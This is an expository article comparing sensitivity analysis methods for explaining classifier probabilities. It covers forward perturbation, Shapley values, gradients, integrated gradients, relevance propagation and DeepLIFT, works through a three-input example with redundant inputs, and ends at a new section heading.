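# Sensitivity analysis for explaining classifier outputs: forward and backward influence compared with heuristic search

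## Which inputs drive a classifier's predicted probability?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output changes when its inputs change. For a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, the output of interest is usually a probability, such as the probability that a patient will develop heart disease or that a borrower will default. People who receive this number often want to know which inputs produced it, or what would have to change to lower it. Some methods measure the influence of each input, either by changing the input and running the classifier again or by tracing the output back to the inputs. Heuristic search looks through combinations of changes for a good one, without measuring each input's influence.

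### Scores, probabilities and decisions

A classifier takes a list of inputs, or features, and returns a class or a probability for each class. In *Generalized Inverse Classification*, Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016) use the example of Patient 29. Their classifier estimated this patient's risk of cardiovascular disease at 55% from inputs such as medications, lab measurements, diet and age.

Many classifiers reach the probability in two steps. They first compute a score, or logit, a number without upper or lower limit that is higher when the inputs favour the class. A squashing function then turns the score *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. With two classes it is usually the logistic function:

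*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds about 0.23 to the probability, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about 0.01. An input may therefore have a large effect on the score but little effect on the probability, so anyone who explains a prediction has to specify which of the two they are explaining. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, uses the score when there are several classes, while *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the probability.

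A decision depends on more than the predicted probability. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) notes that a bank may lend to an applicant with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. The bank combines the probability with costs and benefits and compares the result with a threshold. An input can therefore shift the probability a good deal without changing the decision, or shift it only slightly and still change the decision if the case is close to the threshold.

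### One prediction or the whole model

An input can be important to a model in general without being important to a particular prediction. Baehrens and colleagues show this with a classifier that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. They described each of 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained the classifier on 2,000 of them, and computed how the predicted probability for each remaining compound would respond to a small change in each count. Among compounds that contain an epoxide, a substructure that tends to cause mutations, a small increase in the epoxide count raised the predicted probability for almost all non-steroids but slightly lowered it for almost all steroids. An average over all compounds would have hidden this difference. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides.

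Results for single cases can still be combined to describe the classifier's overall behavior. When Baehrens and colleagues averaged the effects over the test compounds and ranked the 142 substructures, nine of the ten known mutagenic ones came out close to the top. But individual results, such as those for the steroids, cannot be recovered from the average.

The usual words for this distinction are "local" and "global", which can mislead because their meanings vary. In engineering, a local analysis concerns one point in the space of possible inputs, and a global analysis concerns the whole space. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) apply both words to explanations of a single prediction. They use "local" for the effect of tiny changes and "global" for the effect of an input compared with its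 absence.

### Rate, removal and the best affordable change

Even for a single prediction, "which inputs matter?" can mean at least three things.

The gradient lists the rates at which the output changes with each input at one point. A positive entry means that a small increase in the input raises the output, and a large entry means that the output changes quickly with that input. Sensitivity in this sense describes how the output varies, not its value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects cars, where the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car.

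One way to measure an input's influence is to remove it and see how much the output falls. A classifier normally expects a value for every input, so removing one means replacing its value with another. Zero is a common choice. Sarpong and Commey also list the average of the data, values drawn at random from the training examples and, for images, a blurred copy. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off between removing an input and using the gradient. Removal is the more natural thing to ask about, but a good replacement value is hard to choose. The gradient needs no replacement value but covers only infinitesimal changes.

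*Which set of changes would alter the output most within a given budget?* The answer is a plan that may change several inputs together. Some inputs, such as age, cannot change, and others are hard to change. Lash and colleagues use the term "inverse classification" for lowering the probability of an unwanted class in this way.

Ancona and colleagues use two investments to show how ranking inputs by rate differs from ranking them by removal. After ten years, each dollar in the first investment becomes 1.05 dollars and each dollar in the second becomes 10, so by rate the second matters almost ten times as much. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first matters more by removal, because it contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Both rankings are correct, but neither settles where the next 5,000 dollars should go, because the formula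 doesn't include whether the second investment still accepts new money.

For real classifiers, a ranking of inputs by importance is an even poorer guide to which inputs to change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a scoring system that refuses an applicant credit, with annual income and loan amount as the two most important inputs. The applicant can't tell from the importance weights alone whether changing one of these inputs would be enough to get credit, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would not be enough.

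This analysis describes only the classifier. A better diet may lower Patient 29's predicted risk without lowering the actual risk by as much, or at all. Estimating the effect on actual risk requires assumptions about what causes heart disease, and these can't be obtained by probing the classifier.

### Forward influence, backward influence and heuristic search

To measure forward influence, the analyst records the classifier's output, alters or removes one input, runs the classifier again and takes the difference between the two outputs. The analyst doesn't need to know how the classifier works internally, so the procedure works on any classifier that accepts new inputs. It can be slow, because testing *n* inputs one at a time takes *n* runs on top of the original. Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this kind that can take hours for a single image.

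Backward influence is computed by starting at the output and working back through the classifier to the inputs. In a neural network, which computes its output in successive layers, a quantity is passed from each layer to the one before it until every input has an attribution, a number for its share in the prediction. The simplest such quantity is the gradient; other methods use different rules for passing values back. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, divide the field into "forward propagation" and "backpropagation" approaches, and stress that backpropagation is efficient because one backward pass covers every input. However, it requires access to the classifier's internals. The attributions can also be hard to relate to any actual change in the output, as Ancona and colleagues warn, whereas forward methods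 measure such a change directly.

Forward methods correspond only loosely to measuring the effect of removing an input, and backward methods to measuring a rate of change. Martins and Hwang (2013), in *Review and Unification of Methods for Computing Derivatives of Multidisciplinary Computational Models*, describe the simplest way to get a gradient, which is to change each input slightly, rerun the model, and divide the change in the output by the change in the input. This is a forward method, but it measures a rate. Several backward methods compare the input with a replacement value, so they aim at something closer to the effect of removal.

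Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to try many candidate changes to a case, with no guarantee of finding the best one. One version, hill climbing, starts from the original case, tries several small changes, moves to one that improves the output, and repeats. Genetic algorithms keep a population of altered cases and recombine the better ones. Both only need to run the model, so they can handle classifiers that have no usable gradient, such as decision trees. The search produces a changed case and its new probability, but not necessarily a measure of how much each input mattered.

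"Forward" and "backward" also have an older, unrelated use, for adding and removing a model's inputs one by one, respectively. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) lists both procedures among the ways to rank a network's inputs.

### Origins

Sensitivity analysis grew out of the statistical design of experiments. It took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had the computing power to run experiments on simulations, according to Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*. Hydrologists, economists and nuclear safety engineers used it to find out which uncertain quantities their models depended on. Two standard tools date from around 1990: Sobol's indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs, and Morris's screening method, which moves through the input space by changing one input at a time. Engineers who optimise designs came to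 use "sensitivity analysis" more narrowly, to mean computing derivatives.

Sensitivity analysis has been used to explain the conclusions of opaque programs for nearly as long. Baehrens and colleagues trace this use to expert systems, programs that reasoned from stored specialist knowledge: Horvitz, Breese and Henrion used sensitivity analysis as a guiding principle for explanations in 1988, and in 1992 Suermondt measured the weight of a piece of evidence by leaving it out and comparing the resulting probabilities. For neural networks, Pizarroso and colleagues list Garson's 1991 ranking of inputs by connection weights, work on partial derivatives by Zurada and by Dimopoulos in 1994 and 1995, and a 1996 method by Lek that varies one input while the others stay fixed. This early work mostly analyzed the network as a whole, often to find inputs that could be removed. Methods for explaining single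 predictions from many types of classifier came in 2008 and 2009, when Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko compared predictions with and without an input and Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient of the probability.

Machine learning researchers developed many of these methods with little regard for the older field of sensitivity analysis, and Scholbeck and colleagues complain of reinvention. They argue that interpreting a machine learning model is sensitivity analysis under another name. The claim is hard to dispute for methods that perturb inputs or take derivatives. They also apply it to counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that receive a different decision. That seems too broad, because a search can find a good change without measuring the influence of any single input. Lash and colleagues more cautiously call inverse classification "akin to" sensitivity analysis.

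### A case with two redundant inputs

A classifier with three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, is small enough to check by hand and already awkward to explain. Its score and probability are

*z* = 4 max(*a*, *b*) + 0.5*c* − 2

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

where max(*a*, *b*) is the larger of *a* and *b*. One might think of *a* and *b* as two laboratory tests for the same condition, of which only the stronger result counts, and of *c* as a weak separate sign. The case to explain has *a* = 1, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 1. Its score is 4 + 0.5 − 2 = 2.5, and its probability is 0.924. Removing an input sets it to 0.

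The inputs *a* and *b* interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A small increase in *b* does nothing while *a* is larger, but it would raise the score if *a* were absent. More specifically, the inputs are redundant, because either is enough to keep the score high. If *a* is removed, *b* keeps the maximum nearly unchanged, and the score collapses only when both are removed. Shrikumar and colleagues show a purer case of the same problem in a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, removing either one changes nothing.

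The input *c* adds half a point to the score whatever *a* and *b* are, so it does not interact with them in the score. Its effect on the probability still depends on *a* and *b*, because they determine where the case lies on the logistic curve, and half a point changes the probability less where the curve is flat.

A list of attributions is incomplete when inputs interact. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the importance of an input can depend on the order of removal. In this example, *a* matters little if it is removed first and a great deal if *b* has already been removed. As Ancona and colleagues observe, a single number per input cannot record both facts, so each method has to drop or blend something. As a result, methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank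 correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The methods disagree about this case too. They differ on whether *a* or *c* ranks higher, and several give *b* no credit, although *b* alone would keep the score almost as high.

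## Forward influence: changing inputs and rerunning the classifier

The simplest forward methods change one input at a time and record how much the output changes. The meaning of the result depends on whether the new value is very close to the old one, represents the input's absence, or is one of a series that covers the input's whole range.

### Small steps

With a very small step *h*, the procedure estimates one entry of the gradient:

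rate for input *i* ≈ [*f*(*x* with *xᵢ* + *h*) − *f*(*x*)] / *h*

Here *f*(*x*) is the output for the case *x*, and the quotient is called a finite difference. In the example with two redundant inputs, raising *a* from 1 to 1.01 raises the score from 2.5 to 2.54, a rate of 4. The same step gives a rate of 0.5 for *c* and 0 for *b*, because *b* is still smaller than *a* after the step. For a neural network, a backward pass gives the same rates with less computation.

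Too large a step gives the wrong rate. For example, raising *b* by 0.2 takes it past *a*, so the estimated rate is 2 instead of 0. If the step is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference between the two nearly equal outputs. Decision trees are harder to handle because their output is constant between thresholds. A small step usually changes nothing, and a slightly larger one may cause a jump. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, behaves much the same way.

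### Sweeping an input through its range

Cortez and Embrechts, in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, vary an input across its whole range instead of by one step. They hold the other inputs at a baseline, such as their averages, and move one input through evenly spaced values (six by default) from its minimum to its maximum. They then summarise the outputs by their range, their variance, or the average absolute change from one value to the next. They call this last measure the gradient, although it isn't divided by the step size. The outputs can also be plotted as a curve. For a classifier that detects very good white wine, the curve showed that the probability rose most between pH 3.4 and 3.5.

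Sweeping one input at a time can rank the inputs in the wrong order. Cortez and Embrechts tested this on artificial data with three inputs, where the first accounted for about 70% of the effect on the outcome, the second for most of the rest, and the third for nothing. When a neural network predicted the outcome as a number, the sweeps ranked the inputs correctly. When they divided the same outcome into three classes, the sweeps mostly ranked the second input first, even though the network classified over 98% of test cases correctly. This is probably because the baseline lay in the narrow middle class, so sweeping either the first or the second input crossed into both of the other classes.

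Sweeping all three inputs together, with twelve values each, corrected the ranking when the network returned class probabilities, but not always when it returned only a class. With more inputs, a joint sweep soon requires too much computation. The wine data have 11 inputs, and six values of each make more than 362 million combinations, so Cortez and Embrechts swept pairs of inputs instead.

The baseline can also be the case being explained. In the example, that would not help with *b*, because when *a* is 1, the output does not change as *b* goes from 0 to 1.

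### Removing one input

Removing inputs one at a time also hides the joint effect of the two laboratory tests, *a* and *b*. With 0 as the replacement value, removing both tests lowers the probability by 0.742, but removing *a* alone lowers it by only 0.033, and removing *b* alone does not lower it. Removing *c*, the weak separate sign, lowers the probability by 0.043, from 0.924 to 0.881. Ranking the inputs by their individual effects would therefore put *c* first and make the two tests seem almost irrelevant.

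Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value, and for an input such as blood pressure an absurd one. In their 2008 method, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko did not settle on a single value. They compared the prediction with the average prediction over the values the input might have had. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, write this as

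*φᵢ*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₁, …, *xᵢ*, …, *xₙ*) − E[*f*(*x*₁, …, *Xᵢ*, …, *xₙ*)]

The first term is the prediction with knowledge of input *i*. The second is the expected prediction without that knowledge, where *Xᵢ* varies as it does in the data while the other inputs stay fixed. If *c* in the example is 0 as often as it is 1, the expected prediction without knowledge of *c* is 0.902. The influence of *c* is then 0.022, half the value obtained by replacing *c* with 0.

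This formula still changes one input at a time, so it fails when inputs are redundant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both get an influence of 0. The same happens with trained classifiers. In one artificial data set, the class is 1 if the first two inputs are equal or if the fifth is 1. For a case that met both conditions, changing any single input left a neural network's prediction the same, so every input would have got an influence of 0.

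### Averaging over all subsets

The remedy of Štrumbelj and Kononenko is to measure an input's effect against every subset of the other inputs and average the results. Suppose the analyst removes all the inputs and then puts them back one by one in random order, noting how much the output changes when input *i* returns. The average of this change over all possible orders is the input's Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. As a formula,

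*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all subsets *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* keep their values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

In the example, *a* raises the score by 4 if it is restored before *b*, and by only 0.4 if it is restored after. Both orders are equally likely, so *a* contributes 2.2 on average. Input *b* adds 3.6 if it is restored before *a* and nothing if after, for an average of 1.8, while *c* always adds 0.5. The three contributions sum to 4.5, the difference between the original score of 2.5 and the score of −2 with all inputs removed.

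| Input | Rate of the score | Fall in score if removed alone | Shapley value, score | Fall in probability if removed alone | Shapley value, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.033 | 0.397 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.356 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.053 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the formula by splitting every interaction equally among the inputs involved. In "1 OR 1", the probability that the output is 1 is 3/4 when both values are unknown. Learning either value alone raises it by 1/4, and so does learning both. The interaction is therefore 1/4 − (1/4 + 1/4) = −1/4. Half of this is added to each value's 1/4, so each value's contribution is 1/8.

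Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players with the same effect get the same share, a player with no effect gets nothing, and the shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. These properties are attractive for an attribution, but they don't make it a prediction of what removing an input will do. The value of 1.8 for *b* is an average over situations, most of which differ from the present one, where removing *b* doesn't change the score.

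### Counting model runs

Computing exact Shapley values for *n* inputs takes 2ⁿ model runs, one for each subset of the inputs, if removed inputs are replaced with fixed values. Removing inputs one at a time takes *n* + 1 runs. The exact Shapley calculation needs 8 runs for three inputs and over a million for 20, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. If the removed inputs have to be averaged over many values, each subset needs many runs.

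In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this by sampling. For each sample of input *i*, their algorithm draws a random order of the inputs and a second case with random values. It then builds two hybrid cases. In both, the inputs before *i* in the order keep their original values, and those after *i* take their values from the random case. Input *i* has its original value in the first hybrid and the random value in the second. The classifier runs once on each hybrid, and the difference between the two outputs is one sample. The average over many samples approaches the Shapley value.

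The number of samples needed depends on how much the differences vary, not on the number of subsets. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per input will put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value. Real classifiers usually need far fewer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested eight types of classifier on 23 data sets. On the artificial data sets, which had few enough inputs to compute exact values, about 1,000 samples per input gave reasonably small errors, and more than 10,000 gave consistently very close estimates. Most explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop at the stricter precision. The method became impractically slow on a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 inputs, where a single explanation could take more than an hour.

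At 1,000 samples per input, sampling takes 2,000*n* runs. With up to 14 inputs, that is more than the 2ⁿ runs the exact calculation needs, so the exact calculation is better for small problems. With 20 inputs, sampling takes 40,000 runs instead of 1,048,576.

Later work reduced the computation further. In 2013 Štrumbelj and Kononenko took more samples for the inputs whose differences varied most, which reduced the error considerably for the same number of runs and made it possible to produce explanations with a few dozen inputs in real time. Going through a whole order, putting back one input after another, also saves runs. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), which is about the value of training examples rather than inputs, counts *n* + 1 evaluations for a whole order, which together yield a sample for every item.

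Pairing each order with its reverse also helps. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that a single order and its reverse give the exact answer if no interaction involves more than two inputs, which is true of the example's score. Putting the inputs back in the order *a*, *b*, *c* adds 4, 0 and 0.5. In the reverse order, *a* adds 0.4, *b* adds 3.6 and *c* adds 0.5. The averages for *a*, *b* and *c* are 2.2, 1.8 and 0.5.

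The best-known estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses regression instead. It comes from *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee brought six earlier attribution methods into one framework, SHAP. Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of input subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, with one coefficient per input. If every subset is included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Leverage SHAP improves how the subsets are chosen, and *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes Leverage SHAP's estimates as state of the art.

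### Why it works on any classifier

Shapley values, like the effects of single removals, can be computed from the classifier's inputs and outputs alone, so the classifier can run on someone else's server. Štrumbelj and Kononenko ran the same algorithm on decision trees, random forests, naive Bayes, support vector machines, neural networks, logistic regression and two kinds of boosted classifier.

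That makes it possible to compare different types of classifiers on one case. In a data set of animals, a decision tree and a random forest both classified the same animal as a bird. The tree relied only on feathers. In the forest, having two legs contributed most, followed by smaller contributions from feathers and the lack of teeth and hair. Another random forest predicted that a patient's breast cancer would not recur, and the attributions showed that this was mostly due to the low number of affected lymph nodes. Oncologists told Štrumbelj and Kononenko that they found such explanations very useful.

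An analyst who can see inside the classifier may save time. For random forests and other tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values by following the branches instead of going through all the subsets of inputs, but it works only for tree-based models.

### Inputs unlike any in the training data

The main objection to removing inputs is that it creates cases unlike those in the classifier's training data. If *a* and *b* are tests for the same condition, a patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 may not exist. A photograph with a grey square or a sentence with a missing word is just as artificial. The classifier still returns an output for these cases, and the method treats that output as informative.

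In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) don't think it is quite right to say that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input was strange, which is a common version of the objection. They see no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because the input changed and the output changed with it. Their own objection concerns people's expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data about the evidence for and against a decision.

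In a hypothetical example, the language model BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the analyst replaces it with a special MASK token and compares the outputs. Because each input is a single word, every comparison uses the model's output for MASK by itself. But MASK never occurs in the training data for this task, so that output must come largely from the random starting weights and the settings of the training procedure. The method could therefore give different explanations for two models that had learned the same things about words.

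Hase and colleagues address this by training the classifier on such inputs. Each training batch also contains a second copy of every text, with the same label but with a random 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Across six data sets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points. The loss seems small, but the classifier has to be trained this way before it is in use. Retraining a deployed classifier produces a different one, and the explanation then applies to the new classifier. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that the influence of the starting weights disappears.

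The method of removing a token matters more when the classifier has not been retrained. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, removing the same random tokens with each. Accuracy stayed highest when they used the MASK token or blocked the model's attention to the removed positions. Setting a token's internal representation to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than MASK, and averaging over plausible substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. After training on texts with removed tokens, the differences between the methods they retested almost disappeared.

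### Which replacement value?

Even when the replacement values are familiar, the choice of values can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the replacement values are 0 and 0, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If they are 1 and 0, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are valid because each compares the case with a different reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) concludes that an attribution means little unless its reference is stated, because an "important" input may only be the one furthest from the reference. As an alternative to zero or the average, the paper draws replacement values from real states close to the one being explained.

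Replacing an input with a fixed value takes little computation but can create unrealistic cases. Values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining inputs can still form impossible combinations. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that drawing values consistent with the remaining inputs gives more realistic cases but takes more computation. With these values, an input the classifier ignores can also receive credit because it is correlated with one the classifier uses. Realistic replacements are therefore better suited to learning what information the inputs carry than to learning how the classifier uses them.

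Recent papers disagree about using MASK to remove words from a language model's input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends it as a way to delete a word's meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) limits that claim to models that have learned to fill in masked tokens, such as its own diffusion model. Autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, have not learned a symbol for missing information. The second position is more convincing, and it fits the results of Hase and colleagues, since BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on masked text before they were trained to classify.

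Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that replacing parts of an input can badly mislead. Their classifier recognised a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. They measured this bias by comparing how often the classifier predicted each class with and without removals. Changing the replacement value reduced the bias on some data sets but not on others. XGBoost, a widely used method for building sets of trees, can handle missing values by itself, but on breast cancer data this roughly doubled the bias.

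A simple linear correction of the classifier's scores worked, fitted so that predictions on inputs with parts removed agreed better with predictions on the intact inputs. It often matched or beat retraining and left the original classifier unchanged. The attributions then describe the corrected classifier, which is a smaller compromise than explaining a retrained model.

It is less clear that the way an absent input is represented matters to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed only in this respect. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than giving them no explanation. Several versions made participants more confident, including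 the one that drew values consistent with the remaining inputs. Participants found replacement by zero confusing. The version they found clearest drew each absent input independently of all the others, without trying to produce realistic combinations.

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In 2013 Štrumbelj and Kononenko asked 122 computer science students to work out from examples what a model did and to predict its output for new cases. The students made smaller errors when they also had attributions for the examples. The attributions always came in the second round, so practice may account for some of the gain, although the 66 students who had a different task in each round also improved. The tasks were easy to explain too, with three inputs each and attributions of 0 for the irrelevant ones. But the students had to predict the model's output, while the analysts had to judge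 whether a case was really risky. Attributions can help people understand a classifier well enough to predict its output without showing them when it is wrong.

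## Backward influence: tracing the output back to the inputs

The simplest result of a backward pass is the gradient. It takes little computation, but it can be 0 for an input that matters. Most later backward methods are designed to correct this.

### The chain rule, from output to input

A computer evaluates a classifier as a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) describes automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of calculus to this sequence. Each operation's rate of change is easy to write down. Multiplying the rates along a path from an input to the output gives the rate for the whole path, and if several paths lead from the same input, their rates add up.

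The example with two redundant laboratory tests has three operations:

*m* = max(*a*, *b*)

*z* = 4*m* + 0.5*c* − 2

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The program first runs forward and stores *m* = 1, *z* = 2.5 and *p* = 0.924. It then works back from *p*. The slope of the logistic function is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.070 here. The score rises by 4 for each unit of *m* and by 0.5 for each unit of *c*, so the probability rises at a rate of 4 × 0.070 = 0.280 with *m* and 0.5 × 0.070 = 0.035 with *c*. Because *m* equals *a*, the larger of the two tests, the probability rises at the same rate with *a* as with *m*, and small changes in *b* don't affect it. The gradient of the probability is therefore 0.280 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 0.035 for *c*.

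Forward-mode differentiation applies the chain rule in the other direction, from the inputs to the output. The program computes a derivative along with each value. Starting with a rate of 1 for *a*, it gets 1 for *m*, 4 for *z* and 0.280 for *p*. This pass gives the rate for *a* only, so *b* and *c* each need a separate pass. Despite its name, forward mode requires the same access to the classifier's internals as the backward pass, and unlike a finite difference, it has no step size to choose.

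Computing a full gradient over *n* inputs takes about *n* runs in forward mode. Reverse mode, which works from output to input, takes a small constant multiple of the time for one run, however many inputs there are. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so forward mode needs about 150,000 runs, while reverse mode needs the equivalent of a few. Reverse mode uses more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. Engineers train neural networks with reverse mode, under the name backpropagation, so the software for it already exists wherever someone has trained one.

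### The gradient as an explanation

Baehrens and colleagues compute an "explanation vector" for a single classification. With two classes, it is the gradient of the probability of the positive class. With more classes, they differentiate the probability that the case does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry means that increasing the input weakens the prediction. The vector points in the direction in which the differentiated probability rises fastest, and projected gradient descent follows the opposite direction to find changes to recommend that lower it.

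In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the same idea to networks that classify images. They plotted the size of each pixel's gradient as a picture called a saliency map, and "saliency" has since become a common name for the plain gradient.

Baehrens and colleagues also described where the gradient can be misleading. They trained a classifier on points in a plane, with one class forming a triangle. Near two of the triangle's edges, a single input accounted for almost all of the gradient, while near the corners and the third edge, both inputs did. Far from the training data, some gradients pointed away from the class they should have pointed towards. These gradients were very small, but a user who looks only at the direction, or rescales each explanation to the same size, would not notice how small they were.

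### Saturation

A gradient can also be small because the evidence is overwhelming, an effect called saturation. For example, a classifier with one input, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10*x*)), gives a case with *x* = 1 a probability of 0.993. The gradient there is only 0.066 because the logistic curve is nearly flat, yet setting *x* to 0 lowers the probability by 0.987. The input is the entire reason for the prediction, and the small gradient means only that a slight change in the input would barely change the probability.

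Explaining the score instead of the probability removes this flat stretch, since the score here is a straight line with slope 10. It doesn't help when the flat stretch lies deeper in the network. In the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the output stops rising once the two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient for each is 0, so the gradient fails just as single removals do.

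### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in 2017. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the case, where the baseline consists of a replacement value for every input. It then multiplies each average rate by the distance the input has moved:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) d*α*

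Here *x* is the case, *x′* is the baseline, and *α* marks the position on the line between them. A program replaces the integral with an average over perhaps 20 points, which takes about 20 forward and backward passes. For the saturated classifier with one input, the line crosses the steep part of the curve, and the attribution is 0.987, the whole rise in probability.

In the example with two tests, the line from a baseline of zeros runs through the points (*α*, 0.9*α*, *α*). After the start, *a* always exceeds *b*, so the rates of the score stay at 4, 0 and 0.5. The attributions are 4 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, which add up to 4.5, the difference in score between the case and the baseline. For the probability, the attributions are 0.716, 0 and 0.089.

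So *b* still gets no credit, but this depends on the path. Raising *b* first and then *a* would give *b* most of the credit, and *b*'s Shapley value of 1.8 is an average over such orders. The straight line also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If *b* were 1.01 instead of 0.9, integrated gradients would give 4.04 to *b* and nothing to *a*, while the Shapley values of the two tests would be almost equal.

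### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Two other methods replace the derivative with a different quantity during the backward pass.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output as an amount to share out. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

*Rⱼ* = Σ*ₖ* [*hⱼwⱼₖ* / Σ*ᵢ* *hᵢwᵢₖ*] × *Rₖ*

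*Rₖ* is the relevance of unit *k*, *hⱼ* is the value of unit *j* in the layer before it, and *wⱼₖ* is the weight of the connection between them. The denominator sums all contributions to unit *k*, including its constant term. A common version adds a small number to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel.

In the example, the score of 2.5 is the sum of 4 from *m*, 0.5 from *c* and −2 from the constant, and the rule assigns exactly these amounts. If the constant gets no share, the 2.5 is split between *m* and *c* as 2.22 and 0.28. The rule does not cover the maximum, so the analyst must add a convention. Passing everything to the larger input gives 4 to *a* and 0 to *b*, while dividing it in proportion to the two values gives 2.11 and 1.89. The analyst's choice of convention, rather than a finding about the classifier, therefore determines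 whether *b* gets any credit.

The basic rule doesn't solve the saturation problem either. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Ancona and colleagues showed that for these networks the rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. In the flat-topped network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the rule therefore gives 0 for both inputs.

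Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to handle such cases. It compares the activation of every unit with a reference activation, the value the unit takes when the network processes a baseline. Instead of the slope at the case, it uses a ratio of differences:

multiplier = (change in a unit's output) / (change in its input)

The method multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, as the chain rule does with derivatives, then multiplies by the change in each input. In the flat-topped network, going from zeros to the case raises the sum by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and each input gets 1/2. Integrated gradients give the same answer, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass once the reference activations are known. It can also track positive and negative contributions separately, which reveals dependencies that would otherwise cancel out.

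DeepLIFT's ratios depend on how the network carries out the calculation, so two networks that return the same output for every input can receive different attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan raised this objection. Integrated gradients avoid this weakness because they use only the gradient of the function as a whole.

### Classifiers made of steps

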